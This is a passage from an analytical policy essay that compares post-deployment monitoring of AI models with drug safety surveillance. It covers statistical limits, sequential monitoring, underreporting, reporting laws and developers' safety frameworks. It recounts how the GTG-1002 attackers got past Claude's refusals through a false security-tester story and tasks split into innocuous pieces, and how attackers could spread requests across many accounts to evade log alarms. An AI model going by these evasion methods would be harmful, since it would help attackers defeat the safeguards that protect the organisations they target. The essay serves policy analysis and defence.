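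Drug regulators already work at several levels. The European Medicines Agency's system can calculate the ratio for an active substance, a brand or a formulation, and staff can combine related products. An AI regulator could group scaffolds by features that plausibly affect the danger, such as whether the model can run code, browse the web or work for hours without a person checking. One million sessions split into twenty groups would average 50,000 per group, which gives a limit of 6 in 100,000. This is a sensible compromise, but it depends on knowing which features matter, and researchers understand elicitation much less well than pharmacologists understand drug interactions.

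Even a well-chosen unit may change over time. A scaffold is software, and its maker can rewrite it without changing its name. A useful report would have to state the versions of the model and scaffold, the tools, the prompt and the token budget. A doctor reporting a drug reaction can copy the batch number from the box, but someone harmed by another person's use of an AI model usually has no way of finding out any of these details.

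### One million sessions without harm

In this invented example, a company releases a model, and people use it for one million sessions, spread evenly over a year. No session leads to serious harm, and everyone agrees that any such harm would have come to light. The company expects another million evenly spread sessions next year and wants to know how bad that year could be.

If the rate is constant, the rule of three puts it at no more than 3 per million sessions, so the second year should bring at most 3 harms on average. The actual number could be higher by chance. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, the probability of more than 3 harms would be about 35 per cent.

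Now suppose that people keep finding better ways to elicit harmful capabilities, and the rate doubles every six months. It then quadruples each year, so the rate at time t, in years, is r × 4^t, where r is the rate at release. The expected number of harms in the first year is

1,000,000 × r × (4 − 1) / ln 4 ≈ 2.16 million × r.

The quiet year limits this number to 3, as before, so r is at most about 1.4 per million. But the rate at any point in the second year is four times the rate at the same point in the first, so the second year may bring 12 harms. By the end of that year the rate has doubled four times and may be 16 × 1.4, or about 22 per million, which is 7.4 times the limit on the first-year average.

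The same record gives very different limits for other growth rates:

| Assumed growth | Harms allowed in year two, on average | Highest rate allowed at the end of year two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 per million |
| Doubles every year | 6 | 8 per million |
| Doubles every six months | 12 | 22 per million |
| Doubles every three months | 48 | 142 per million |
| Starts at an unknown threshold | No limit | No limit |

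The last row covers a harm that requires a capability nobody could elicit in the first year. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and no available set-up gets the model past the seventh. There will then be no successful attacks in the first year, whether the second year brings one or a thousand. A record is evidence against a hypothesis only if the hypothesis made that record less likely, so a first year without attacks is not evidence against a thousand in the second.

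Capabilities seldom appear overnight, but a smooth improvement can have almost the same effect as a threshold. Suppose that ten of the million sessions each year are attempts at the ten-step attack, and that every step must succeed. If the model completes each step half the time, an attempt succeeds about once in 1,000, and the company should expect 0.01 successful attacks a year. If better scaffolds raise the success rate to 90 per cent per step, the same ten attempts should produce about 3.5 successful attacks. The first year would pass without a successful attack about 99 times in 100, even though the model could already complete each step half the time.

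Carpenter and Ezell describe a related tendency, which Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem, in which people tend to assume that the worst thing on record is the worst that can happen. They think this is especially risky for AI because more capable models can make harm possible in ways nobody has seen before. But they also say that an imagined catastrophe doesn't by itself justify the strictest possible rule.

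### Why the growth rate has to come from capability tests

If the company records no harms in the first year, its data limit only the expected total for that year. A constant rate of 1 per million and a rate that rises steeply but gives the same total fit that record equally well, so the company can't use the record to choose a row in that table.

A few harms would be weak evidence of whether the rate is constant or growing. If the rate is constant, half of the year's harms should fall in the second half, whereas if it doubles every six months, two-thirds should. Suppose there are three harms, all after June. The chance of this is one in eight with a constant rate and about three in ten with the growing one, so it is only 2.4 times as likely if the rate is growing. To have an 80 per cent chance of telling the two apart by the timing of the harms, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false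 alarm, the company would need roughly 55 harms, which may be tolerable if they are rude replies but not if they are attacks on hospitals.

Statisticians who study records with no events reach a similar conclusion in a different way. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a prior, a statement of earlier beliefs. When the data contain no events, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Analysts who want to avoid taking a position often choose a prior meant to express ignorance, but several such priors exist, and they can give different estimates. For the million sessions, one common choice gives an average estimate of 1 harm per million and another gives half that. The paper recommends openly putting all the available information into the prior. It also warns that upper limits adopted out of caution can be counterproductive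 when people use them in later decisions.

For a released model, the relevant outside information is how much more it can be made to do this year than last. Capability tests can measure this before anyone gets hurt. In the ten-step example, testers who run the steps separately would see the success rate per step rise from 50 to 60 and then 70 per cent before any harm had been recorded. They could also test the newest public scaffold in the week it appears, using fixed tasks so that the results can be compared with last year's.

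But a capability test doesn't measure the rate of harm directly. To a first approximation,

harms per session = share of sessions that are harmful attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds.

Testers can estimate the second factor, the success rate, if their tasks resemble real attacks. The first factor, the number of attempts, depends on how many people want to do harm and which tools they prefer, and it may rise because people hear that the attack now works. Better defences can lower the success rate again. There is so little data on how old models improve that a company that writes "doubles every six months" into its safety case is, for now, making a partly informed guess, but stating that guess is still better than assuming a constant rate without saying so.

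Premise 3 therefore needs some rewording, as the first premise did. A stable object is sufficient for counting to work, but it isn't strictly necessary:

*Counts of past harm support a forecast only if the rate stays about the same, or if other evidence shows how it is changing.*

### How long surveillance takes

Drug regulators can learn slowly. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. They looked for withdrawals on safety grounds, new boxed warnings (placed prominently on the label) and official safety announcements. By February 2017, 71 of the medicines had at least one of these. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and the middle half of the cases fell between 2.5 and 6 years.

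Some of the 4.2 years may be the time regulators take to act on a signal. Companies can be slow too. Carpenter and Ezell cite a survey of follow-up studies that companies had promised for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments.

The interval can be shorter for drugs with accelerated approval, among which Downing and colleagues found more safety events. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports a median of 2.2 years to the first safety action for 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved by this route between 2011 and 2020. However, that study also counted ordinary new label warnings, which probably explains part of the difference.

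A warning that comes after four years is still useful if doctors will prescribe the drug for another twenty. AI companies replace their models much sooner. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT in April 2025, about two years later. In Downing's study, at least three-quarters of the drugs that had a safety event had their first one after more than two years. A regulator working at this pace would often finish assessing a model after the provider had moved its customers to the next one, and would then have to decide how much of the finding applied to the new model.

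Measuring by calendar time makes AI surveillance look worse than it is, though, because a new drug may need years to reach a million patients, whereas a popular chatbot can collect a million sessions in a day. If a model ran for 100 million sessions in its first month without serious harm, the upper limit on the rate for that month would be 0.03 per million. Even if the rate then doubled every six months, it would take more than three years to reach 3 per million. A large early record therefore provides some assurance about later years if the rate grows smoothly. It provides none if harm begins at a threshold, because people keep developing new scaffolds as time passes, however many sessions the model has already run.

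Retirement also removes part of the problem, since nobody can misuse a hosted model after its provider switches it off. Open-weight models can't be retired this way, and nobody knows how many sessions people run on their own copies, so a regulator doesn't even have the N needed to calculate 3/N.

### Monitoring for a change in the rate

Defenders of surveillance have a good answer to much of this. Statisticians have designed methods to detect a higher-than-expected rate while the data are still coming in, and analysts can split the reports by version and scaffold. On this view, the object doesn't have to be stable as long as someone watches it closely.

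Testing repeatedly for excess harm raises the chance of a false alarm. If staff test every week and accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm each time, 52 independent tests would give a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Weekly tests of an accumulating record reuse earlier data, so the chance is lower, but it is still well above 5 per cent. Sequential methods control this by setting the risk of a false alarm for the whole period in advance.

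A common one is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT. At each look, staff compare the number of events so far, c, with the number they would expect if the product caused no excess, μ. When c is larger than μ, they calculate

L = c × ln(c / μ) − (c − μ).

L measures how much better the best-fitting higher rate explains the data than the expected rate does. It is called "maximised" because it uses the best-fitting rate, so staff don't have to say beforehand how large an increase they are looking for. They raise a signal once L passes a threshold chosen to keep false alarms over the whole period at 5 per cent. Suppose the threshold is 3.5 and staff expected four events by this point. Ten events give L = 3.2, just below the threshold, and an eleventh raises it to 4.1, which is enough for a signal.

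Brown, Kulldorff and colleagues (2007), in *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks*, tried the test on old records from nine American health plans. The records covered about eight million people over six years, according to the review *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*. The test found four of five already known harms, after between 13 and 39 months, and raised no alarm for two control drugs. This is encouraging, but Brown and colleagues knew which drugs and illnesses to pair, and a regulator facing a new harm doesn't.

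The FDA's Sentinel system, which actively monitors drug safety on a national scale, began as a pilot in 2009 and became a full system in 2016. It was built mainly to check quickly on signals from other sources, but the FDA has more recently also used it to look for unsuspected harms. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* (Norén, Donegan and colleagues, 2025) describes three such studies, one of them on the diabetes and weight-loss drug semaglutide. The alerts matched what doctors already knew about the products, and none led to a new signal. The paper also cites a review of more than 2,400 drug safety signals from 1986 to 2019, in which only 2.9 per cent rested on epidemiological data. Most of those used the data to assess a suspicion raised by other means.

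Sentinel's record doesn't show that close monitoring would fail for AI. Health records are patchy, and an illness may have many causes. A company that hosts its own model can log each session's model version, account, tools and token count, which is far more than an insurer knows about a patient's tablets. Where the harm itself appears in the logs, a provider should be able to do better than any drug regulator.

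These methods have their own stability assumptions, however. The first is that μ is right. When the developers of the American Vaccine Safety Datalink tried an early sequential test, it suggested that an older whooping cough vaccine caused fewer seizures than its replacement, which contradicted the pre-approval studies. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* explains that recorded seizure rates had been drifting, most likely because the health plans were collecting more data. An AI provider would have the same trouble estimating how many attacks to expect in a year when attackers are switching to other models.

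Old data can also slow the test down. If a harm normally happens once every ten weeks but its rate has been triple that since the start, the test, with the same threshold of 3.5, should detect the increase after about 27 weeks. If the rate is normal for 40 weeks and only then triples, the earlier data dilute the evidence, and detection takes about 44 weeks from the change. Staff can avoid this delay by starting a new count when the change happens, if they know when that is. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* lists the arrival of a new vaccine, a switch of brand and an extension to more people as the occasions when sequential monitoring of vaccines works particularly well. All of these have a date. An AI provider knows the dates of its own updates but may not know that somebody has posted a better prompt on a forum.

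*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* identifies one more assumption, that the data from earlier tests won't change afterwards. But they do change, as late records arrive and staff correct old ones. Data on AI incidents seem likely to change too, since a company may discover a break-in months after it happened and learn only later that the intruder used a model.

### Frequent harms and rare catastrophes

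Whether this monitoring is good enough depends mainly on how many events it needs. If the true rate is twice the expected one, then c = 2μ and L is about 0.39 × μ. Staff must therefore see 18 events, where they would have expected 9, before L reaches 3.5.

When harms are frequent and moderate, 18 events accumulate quickly. Suppose an assistant gives a wrong drug dose in one session out of 1,000. At a million sessions a week, it makes 1,000 errors a week. If a new scaffold with 2 per cent of the traffic doubles the rate among its own users, its errors rise from about 20 a week to 40, and staff should notice within a week or so. The provider can then compare versions, find the faulty one and correct it. Some users will have been harmed first, as happens with drugs, but most of the benefit of surveillance comes from protecting later users. Surveillance can therefore work even if users change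 the model often, provided that enough events accumulate between changes.

The same arithmetic requires 18 events even when each event is a rare catastrophe. Suppose a certain kind of attack on a power grid happens once in 100 million sessions, and the rate doubles. The public will have demanded action on other grounds before any statistical test confirms the doubling. The first such attack would be reason enough to investigate, without a statistical test. Splitting the record by version and scaffold makes the wait for confirmation longer, because each part has fewer events.

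Providers can instead count something more frequent, such as failed attempts. Airlines and hospitals learn a lot from near misses, and a rising number of failed attacks would be a useful warning. But the number of failures can't stand in for the number of successes, because elicitation changes the ratio between them. In the ten-step attack, a model that completes each step half the time fails about 1,000 times for every success. At 90 per cent per step, it fails about twice for every success. A security team that had learned from last year's logs to expect a thousand failures before a success would have almost no warning.

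## When users intend the harm

The calculations so far depend on people reporting harms, or at least a steady share of them. Under the fourth premise, this condition fails for AI models because some of the people who get more out of a model want to hurt others and conceal what they have achieved. People sometimes use medicines to hurt others too, and European drug regulators have a term for this.

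### Misuse and abuse in drug law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2010/84/EU* (2010) describes adverse reactions as "noxious and unintended", and its preamble explains that this definition has to cover harm from mistakes, misuse and abuse as well as from normal doses. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024) sets out the categories:

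- A medication error is an unintended failure in treatment, for example when a pharmacist hands over the wrong strength.
- Off-label use is deliberate and has a medical purpose.
- Misuse is deliberate, inappropriate use outside the terms of the approval.
- Abuse is deliberate excessive use, once or repeatedly, with harmful physical or psychological effects.
- Misuse for illegal purposes is misuse meant to affect another person, such as selling medicines for recreation or drugging someone in order to assault them.

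If any of these makes someone ill, the illness can count as a suspected adverse reaction, and EU countries must record the reports they receive. A company must send a serious case to EudraVigilance within 15 days of learning of it, wherever in the world it occurred, and a non-serious case from inside the EU within 90 days.

In *Should suspicions on drug abuse, misuse or medication error of MP*, the Czech medicines regulator SÚKL tells companies not to report misuse to EudraVigilance, the European database, if it makes nobody ill. It tells them to record these cases for use in judging the product's risks and benefits. EudraVigilance therefore receives reports that people can crush and snort a tablet only after this has hurt someone.

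Drug surveillance does not exclude a harm merely because somebody intended it. The definition of an adverse reaction includes the word "unintended" but doesn't specify whose intention matters. A man who drugs a stranger intends her to lose consciousness, but she didn't intend it. The European Medicines Agency also lists misuse among the sources of adverse reactions.

Pharmacovigilance can find harms from deliberate misuse because the drug acts on a body that a doctor may later examine. A blood test can often identify a sedative even if the victim doesn't know what she swallowed. In cases of abuse, the user and the victim are usually the same person, as with the people who injected Opana ER. They wanted the opioid but also got a blood disorder, which gave them a strong reason to go to hospital and explain what they had taken.

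### Who reports a drug reaction

A doctor who reports a reaction is trying to protect other patients and usually blames only the drug. Reporting a medication error is harder because the doctor may be at fault, so the directive asks countries to handle those reports confidentially. Patients can also report directly, as can friends, relatives and lawyers. Companies have less reason to report problems with their own products, so the law sets deadlines and requires penalties for ignoring them.

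Even with all these potential reporters, most reactions go unreported. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached the reporting system. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94 per cent, and the middle half of the results ran from 82 to 98 per cent. Each report therefore represents about 17 reactions at the median, and between about 6 and 50 across that range.

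Serious cases are reported only somewhat more often. In 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, a median of 85 per cent of cases went unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches in sheets. The national programme received reports of only 4 per cent of the 674 episodes over six years.

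Some under-reporting happens because professionals don't recognise a reaction. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives*, 38 per cent of 132 professionals admitted that they had not always reported the reactions they noticed. But among the 55 who had never reported one, nearly four in five said they would have done so if they had come across a suspected case. It is hard to believe that so many clinicians had never treated a patient with a drug reaction. Attitudes matter as well. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updates the team's earlier review, which found that under-reporting was strongly related to what professionals know and think about reporting.

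Drug surveillance can tolerate missing reports if they are missing fairly evenly. If doctors report 6 per cent of jaundice cases and 6 per cent of all other adverse events, for every drug, the proportional reporting ratio is the same as it would be with complete reporting, although staff have to wait longer for enough cases.

### A harm with no one to report it

Suppose a thief uses an AI model to break into a hospital's payroll system and diverts a month's wages. A valid report of a drug reaction needs at least four things: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a reaction and a suspected product. The hospital could supply the equivalent of the first three but not the fourth, because stolen money carries no trace of the software used to steal it. The thief knows which model he used but would have to confess to a crime to name it. He also sees nothing to report, since the model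 did what he asked.

Suppose, with invented but not extreme figures, that half of such victims notice the intrusion within a year, one in five of those learns that the intruder used a model, half of these can tell which one, and one in five of those reports it. Then 1 per cent of victims would report, compared with the median of 6 per cent that Hazell and Shakir found for drug reactions.

A regulator could tolerate a reporting rate of 1 per cent if it stayed constant. But better elicitation may also help attackers avoid notice, because a set-up that can break into a network unaided can also be told to erase the evidence. If attacks double from 1,000 to 2,000 a year while the share reported falls from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent, the regulator receives ten reports in the first year and eight in the second, which wrongly suggests that attacks are falling. Drug reactions rarely have this problem,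 because liver damage does not become harder to detect as a drug becomes more toxic.

This does not apply to people whom a model harms by accident. A patient who gets a wrong dose from a chatbot knows what she asked and has reason to complain. Premise 4 is about deliberate harm to others, and it is largely right about reports from the public.

### What a hosted provider can see

Drug companies know little about how people use their products. Nobody records each tablet a patient swallows, when they take it or what else they take with it. The directive requires companies to submit periodic safety reports with sales volumes, whatever prescription data they hold and an estimate of how many people have taken the drug. By default, these reports are due every six months for two years after launch, then yearly for two years, then every three years.

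An attacker who uses a hosted AI model can hide his methods from the regulator and the victim, but he has to send them to the company whose model he is using. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) points out that the host still receives and processes the usage data even when an app stands between the user and the model. Logs also record activity that has not yet hurt anyone. If someone builds a scaffold that gets a model further into a test network than anyone has got before, the provider may be able to see it before anyone is harmed.

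A provider that has the data may still fail to find the attack in it. Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions a day, 100 of them from attackers, and a program flags 95 per cent of the attacks and one innocent session in 1,000. It will flag 95 attacks and about 10,000 innocent sessions, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If a second check were just as accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would leave about 90 attacks and 10 innocent sessions, which a small team could read in a day. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because security staff who test their own company's network with permission send much the same requests as an intruder, and both checks will tend to flag them.

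Users also expect privacy. Stein and colleagues suggest that hosts can still analyse usage anonymously for safety, and Ansari notes that inspecting individual requests intrudes on people far more than inspecting a company's training runs. Providers also have little incentive to publish what they find. Publication carries more risk here than in medicine, where a label warning protects patients because doctors read it. A detailed account of how somebody misused a model may teach others to do the same, a risk that Stein and colleagues raise about incident data in general.

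### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a provider catching such an attack in its logs. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed suspicious activity by a group it labelled GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese state sponsored. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

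The attackers had built a scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It broke each intrusion into small technical tasks, assigned them to several copies of the model and tracked the results so that work could continue over several days. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs for testing network security. The group mainly developed the software that connected these tools to the model.

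Claude's training should have made it refuse. The operators got around that training by posing as staff of legitimate security firms doing defensive tests, and by sending tasks that each looked harmless on their own. They changed the model's propensity with a false story and its effective capability with a scaffold, without needing to change its weights.

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a person then took two to ten minutes to review the result and approve the next step. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter announcement. The model's mistakes slowed the attackers down, because it reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so they had to check its results.

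Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because of its sustained activity. It spent the next ten days working out the campaign's extent, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and informing the authorities. It also improved its automatic detection of similar attacks. Ten days is very short compared with the median of 4.2 years in Downing's study of new medicines, but the two periods start from different points. Anthropic counts from the day it noticed the activity and doesn't say when the campaign began.

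By then the intruders had copied data from some of their victims. Anthropic also found signs that they had passed their access to other teams for longer operations, and banning an account does not close a back door in someone else's network. Surveillance limited the harm only after the first victims, as it usually does with drugs. It probably spared some of the remaining targets, although nobody can say how many would otherwise have been breached.

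Outsiders can check very little of this account. The report names no victims and includes no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could use to look for the same intruders. It gives no evidence for the attribution to China. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent comes from Anthropic's analysis of request volumes and timing, and the company has not published its method. The announcement originally claimed "thousands of requests per second", which the company corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story, because the report concludes that defenders need models like Claude. The main events are still plausible, and a company gains little by inventing a failure of its own safeguards, but the details deserve less confidence than the findings of an independent investigation would.

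The case is also ambiguous evidence for the second premise. Anthropic had found criminals using Claude for intrusions in June 2025, but people directed that work much more closely, and Anthropic was struck by how quickly attackers had progressed. A better scaffold may explain the change. But in its announcement, Anthropic attributes the attack partly to model features that were absent or at an early stage a year before, so newer weights are probably part of the explanation too.

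More such groups followed GTG-1002. Malpedia, a malware catalogue run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, lists 37 similar labels for a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. A longer list may reflect better detection as well as more misuse, and it can't include anyone Anthropic failed to notice.

### Many accounts, many copies and no logs

Attackers who know that a provider reads its logs can spread their requests across many accounts. If an alarm goes off when one account makes 20 suspicious requests in a day, an attacker can send 1,000 that day from 100 accounts, ten from each, without triggering it. The provider can try to connect the accounts through payment details, network addresses or the style of the requests. Checking customers' identities, as banks do, would also help, but Ansari notes that this is much easier for the few large customers who rent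 computers to train a model than for huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by programs.

The pattern is even harder to see when users work across several providers. A group could search for weaknesses with one company's model, write code with another's and sort the stolen files with a third. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only what people do with Claude. Banks face a similar problem with money launderers. The obvious remedy is for providers to share what they know, but that raises the privacy concerns again.

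Copying a scaffold can increase the number of attackers. Suppose that a hosted model has 100 million users, that one in a million has the skill to build a scaffold like the one GTG-1002 used, and that one in 10,000 would use it to rob somebody. If skill and malice are unrelated, the expected number of users with both is 0.01. Then one skilled person, perhaps meaning no harm, publishes a working version that one user in 1,000 can run. The expected number of users both able and willing to attack rises to ten, even though the model and the users' intentions are unchanged.

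Copying can also help the provider of a hosted model detect misuse. A hundred people who run the same published scaffold send recognisably similar requests, so a provider that has identified one of them can look for the rest. A public health department that learns how people are tampering with a tablet lacks this advantage, because it cannot look up who else is doing it.

Most of the advantage disappears with open-weight models. Some people run them on rented servers, where a cloud company still holds usage data but may know little about what its customers are doing. Others run them on their own machines, and Stein and colleagues describe these hosts as small and scattered, which makes it difficult to collect data at scale. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model, and the model runs without a provider's filters. A government that wants to attack its neighbours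 can run its own copy, and Ansari rates none of twenty monitoring and control mechanisms as adequate against a capable state that deploys the model itself.

A regulator who wants to monitor open-weight models therefore has to test them directly or track harm to victims, and tracking harm has the same problem of missing reports.

### Whether attackers would use an old model

One reply to the whole argument is that attackers want the best tool available. They will switch when a better model comes out, so new ways to use last year's model hardly matter. On this view, a regulator should watch the newest models and can safely ignore slow growth in what the old ones can do.

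If a regulator has money to test only one model, it should usually test the most capable one that the public can use. Some of the evidence supports this. The operators behind GTG-1002 were well funded and must have known that a hosted provider could log what they did, yet they used a hosted model. AISI found that older models often stop benefiting from larger budgets much sooner than newer ones.

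Attackers care about monitoring as well as capability. Suppose a new hosted model would succeed in 60 per cent of attempts without monitoring, but its provider stops three-quarters of them in time. The attacker's real chance of success is then 15 per cent, which is still better than the 10 per cent chance with an old open-weight model. If a new scaffold raises the old model's success rate to 20 per cent, it becomes the better choice. The new model's provider will then see fewer attacks in its logs even as the total number of successes rises. Attackers will switch sooner if new models are better monitored.

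Attackers also don't always need the best model. Once elicitation has made an old model capable enough for a particular attack, a stronger model adds nothing to that attack. Attackers may prefer the old model if the stronger one is expensive or its provider asks for identification.

The reply also assumes that growth after release happens mainly in old models. But GTG-1002's scaffold connected Claude to its tools through an open standard, so its operators could probably attach a newer model to the same software. The newer model would start with the methods people had developed for its predecessor and improve from there, and its improvement in the first six months would still be growth after release.

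Even if every attacker switched to each new model immediately, counting harms would still not work as surveillance. Each model would attract attackers for only a few months, and the record of harm would restart with every launch. If attackers do switch, that is a good reason to test new models first, but a fairly weak reason to neglect old models that anyone can download.

### What the law requires companies to report

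Several governments now require AI companies to report serious incidents. Stein and colleagues mention that the EU's AI Act requires companies to monitor their products after sale (Article 72) and to report serious incidents (Article 73). Both articles cover high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or medical devices, and the EU has postponed its main rules for these systems to December 2027 at the earliest. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

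California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the largest models. New York's RAISE Act largely follows it and takes effect in January 2027.

| Law | Events that trigger a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days for most incidents with high-risk systems; "without undue delay" for the most capable general-purpose models |
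| California, SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after theft of weights or loss of control; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Broadly the same as California | 72 hours |

Almost every reporting trigger is a harm that has already happened. The exception is deception by a model, which a Californian developer has to report even if nobody was hurt. But that rule concerns how a model behaves towards its developer, and would not cover a user who has worked out how to make an obedient model more dangerous.

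The threshold for harm is also high. Under California's SB 53, a risk counts as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. If the law had been in force in September 2025, Anthropic probably would not have had to report GTG-1002, because the known facts include no deaths, no stolen weights and no damage on that scale. The answer is less certain under the AI Act, and would depend on whether the data theft amounted to serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights.

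European law comes closest to covering new capabilities themselves. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and assess their risks. Signatories to the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act also agree to update that assessment if they have reason to think a model's capabilities have changed materially, for example through new tools or more test-time compute. This would cover a better scaffold if the developer hears about it and considers the change material, but an outsider who discovers the scaffold has no duty to tell anyone. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, but a scaffold that has not yet hurt anyone is not an incident, just as a crushed tablet that has made nobody ill does not go into EudraVigilance.

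## Repeated testing, safety buffers and withdrawal

No one is required to report a scaffold that hasn't hurt anyone, but anyone with access to the model can test that scaffold. A developer or regulator could therefore repeat the same tests on a released model at intervals, using the best elicitation methods known at the time, and detect any increase in danger before someone is harmed. The CDC similarly kept testing an unchanged antibiotic against gonorrhoea bacteria from new patients.

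Repeated tests protect people only if someone runs them in time and acts on a bad result. Developers still make most of the decisions about when to test and whether to act on the results.

### When developers test again

The simplest trigger for retesting is elapsed time. The policy on catastrophic risks that Anthropic adopted in October 2024 required a full new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Anthropic counted in months because it had no better measure of how much these improvements added.

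Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February as version 3.0, which it describes as a voluntary framework. Under that version, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and the protections around them. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of these reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes Risk Reports.

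The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI welcomes the extra transparency but points out that Anthropic's reports still rely largely on what the company discloses about itself. Outsiders therefore depend mostly on Anthropic to tell them whether it has tried a new scaffold on last year's model.

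The older of OpenAI's two rule documents, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tests every frontier model it plans to release. It retests an existing model after a significant change in how people can use it, for example if OpenAI allows fine-tuning, adds major features or publishes the weights. OpenAI makes all of these changes itself. For methods that other people invent, the company promises to follow developments in elicitation and reassess its tests "as needed".

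OpenAI (2026) published the second document in May to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. Under the terms of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, it decides every six months whether to update its risk report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of three cases:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
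- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European code of practice.

The first exception is close to circular, because if outsiders have built a better scaffold, OpenAI can't know whether the model's effective capabilities have changed until it tests the model with that scaffold. The company says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it has reason to believe that a model's risks have changed, but it doesn't promise to. The second exception makes sense if attackers always move to the newest model, but they may have good reasons not to. And because the six-monthly decision covers only the most capable models, it can stop covering an older model that customers still use.

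OpenAI took these exceptions from the European code, which asks signatories to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months unless an exception applies. The code is stricter about how to test. Signatories agree to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as people who might realistically misuse it could. They also agree to monitor models after release. The code suggests methods such as using incident forms and watching public forums and software repositories, where a new scaffold would probably first appear. Independent evaluators should get free access to the most capable versions. But each signatory largely decides how much monitoring is appropriate and how many evaluators are enough.

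In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. The highest was 34 per cent, for the framework Anthropic used before version 3. Many developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps. In California, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but one that has promised only to consider a retest could hardly be fined for not doing one.

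### How to run a retest

A retest should distinguish gains in elicitation from any other changes. Suppose a model completed 12 per cent of a set of hacking tasks on its release day, and a year later it completes 30 per cent in the best new scaffold. Testers should also rerun it in the scaffold from release day. If it still completes 12 per cent there, the extra 18 points come from the new scaffold. If it now completes 20 per cent, something else has changed too, perhaps the software the provider uses to run the model, and the new scaffold accounts for only ten points.

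Retesting is affordable when a program can mark the tasks. A retest with 100 tasks and ten attempts at each task with each of two scaffolds takes 2,000 attempts. An attempt cost AISI about $10 on average, even with a large token limit, so the retest would cost about $20,000. A government institute could test twenty models four times a year for about $1.6 million, or about a sixth of the US AI Safety Institute's budget for 2024.

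Biology tests cost much more, because a program can't check whether a laboratory procedure works. OpenAI distinguishes automated tests, which it runs on every model its framework covers, from "deep dives", which can include work by human experts and laboratory studies. An institute could probably afford only a few deep dives a year, and would have to reserve them for the models with the most worrying automated scores.

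The testers' set-up should also match what the people they are worried about could use. OpenAI describes a good standard for a retest. It says it tests with its highest settings, the best scaffolds available at the time and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. If it plans to release the weights, it says it also fine-tunes the model.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends protections or further tests, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. Most of OpenAI's framework covers what has to happen before release, with much less on what the company must do, and how soon, if a model already in use turns out to be more dangerous than the original tests suggested.

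### How large a safety buffer has to be

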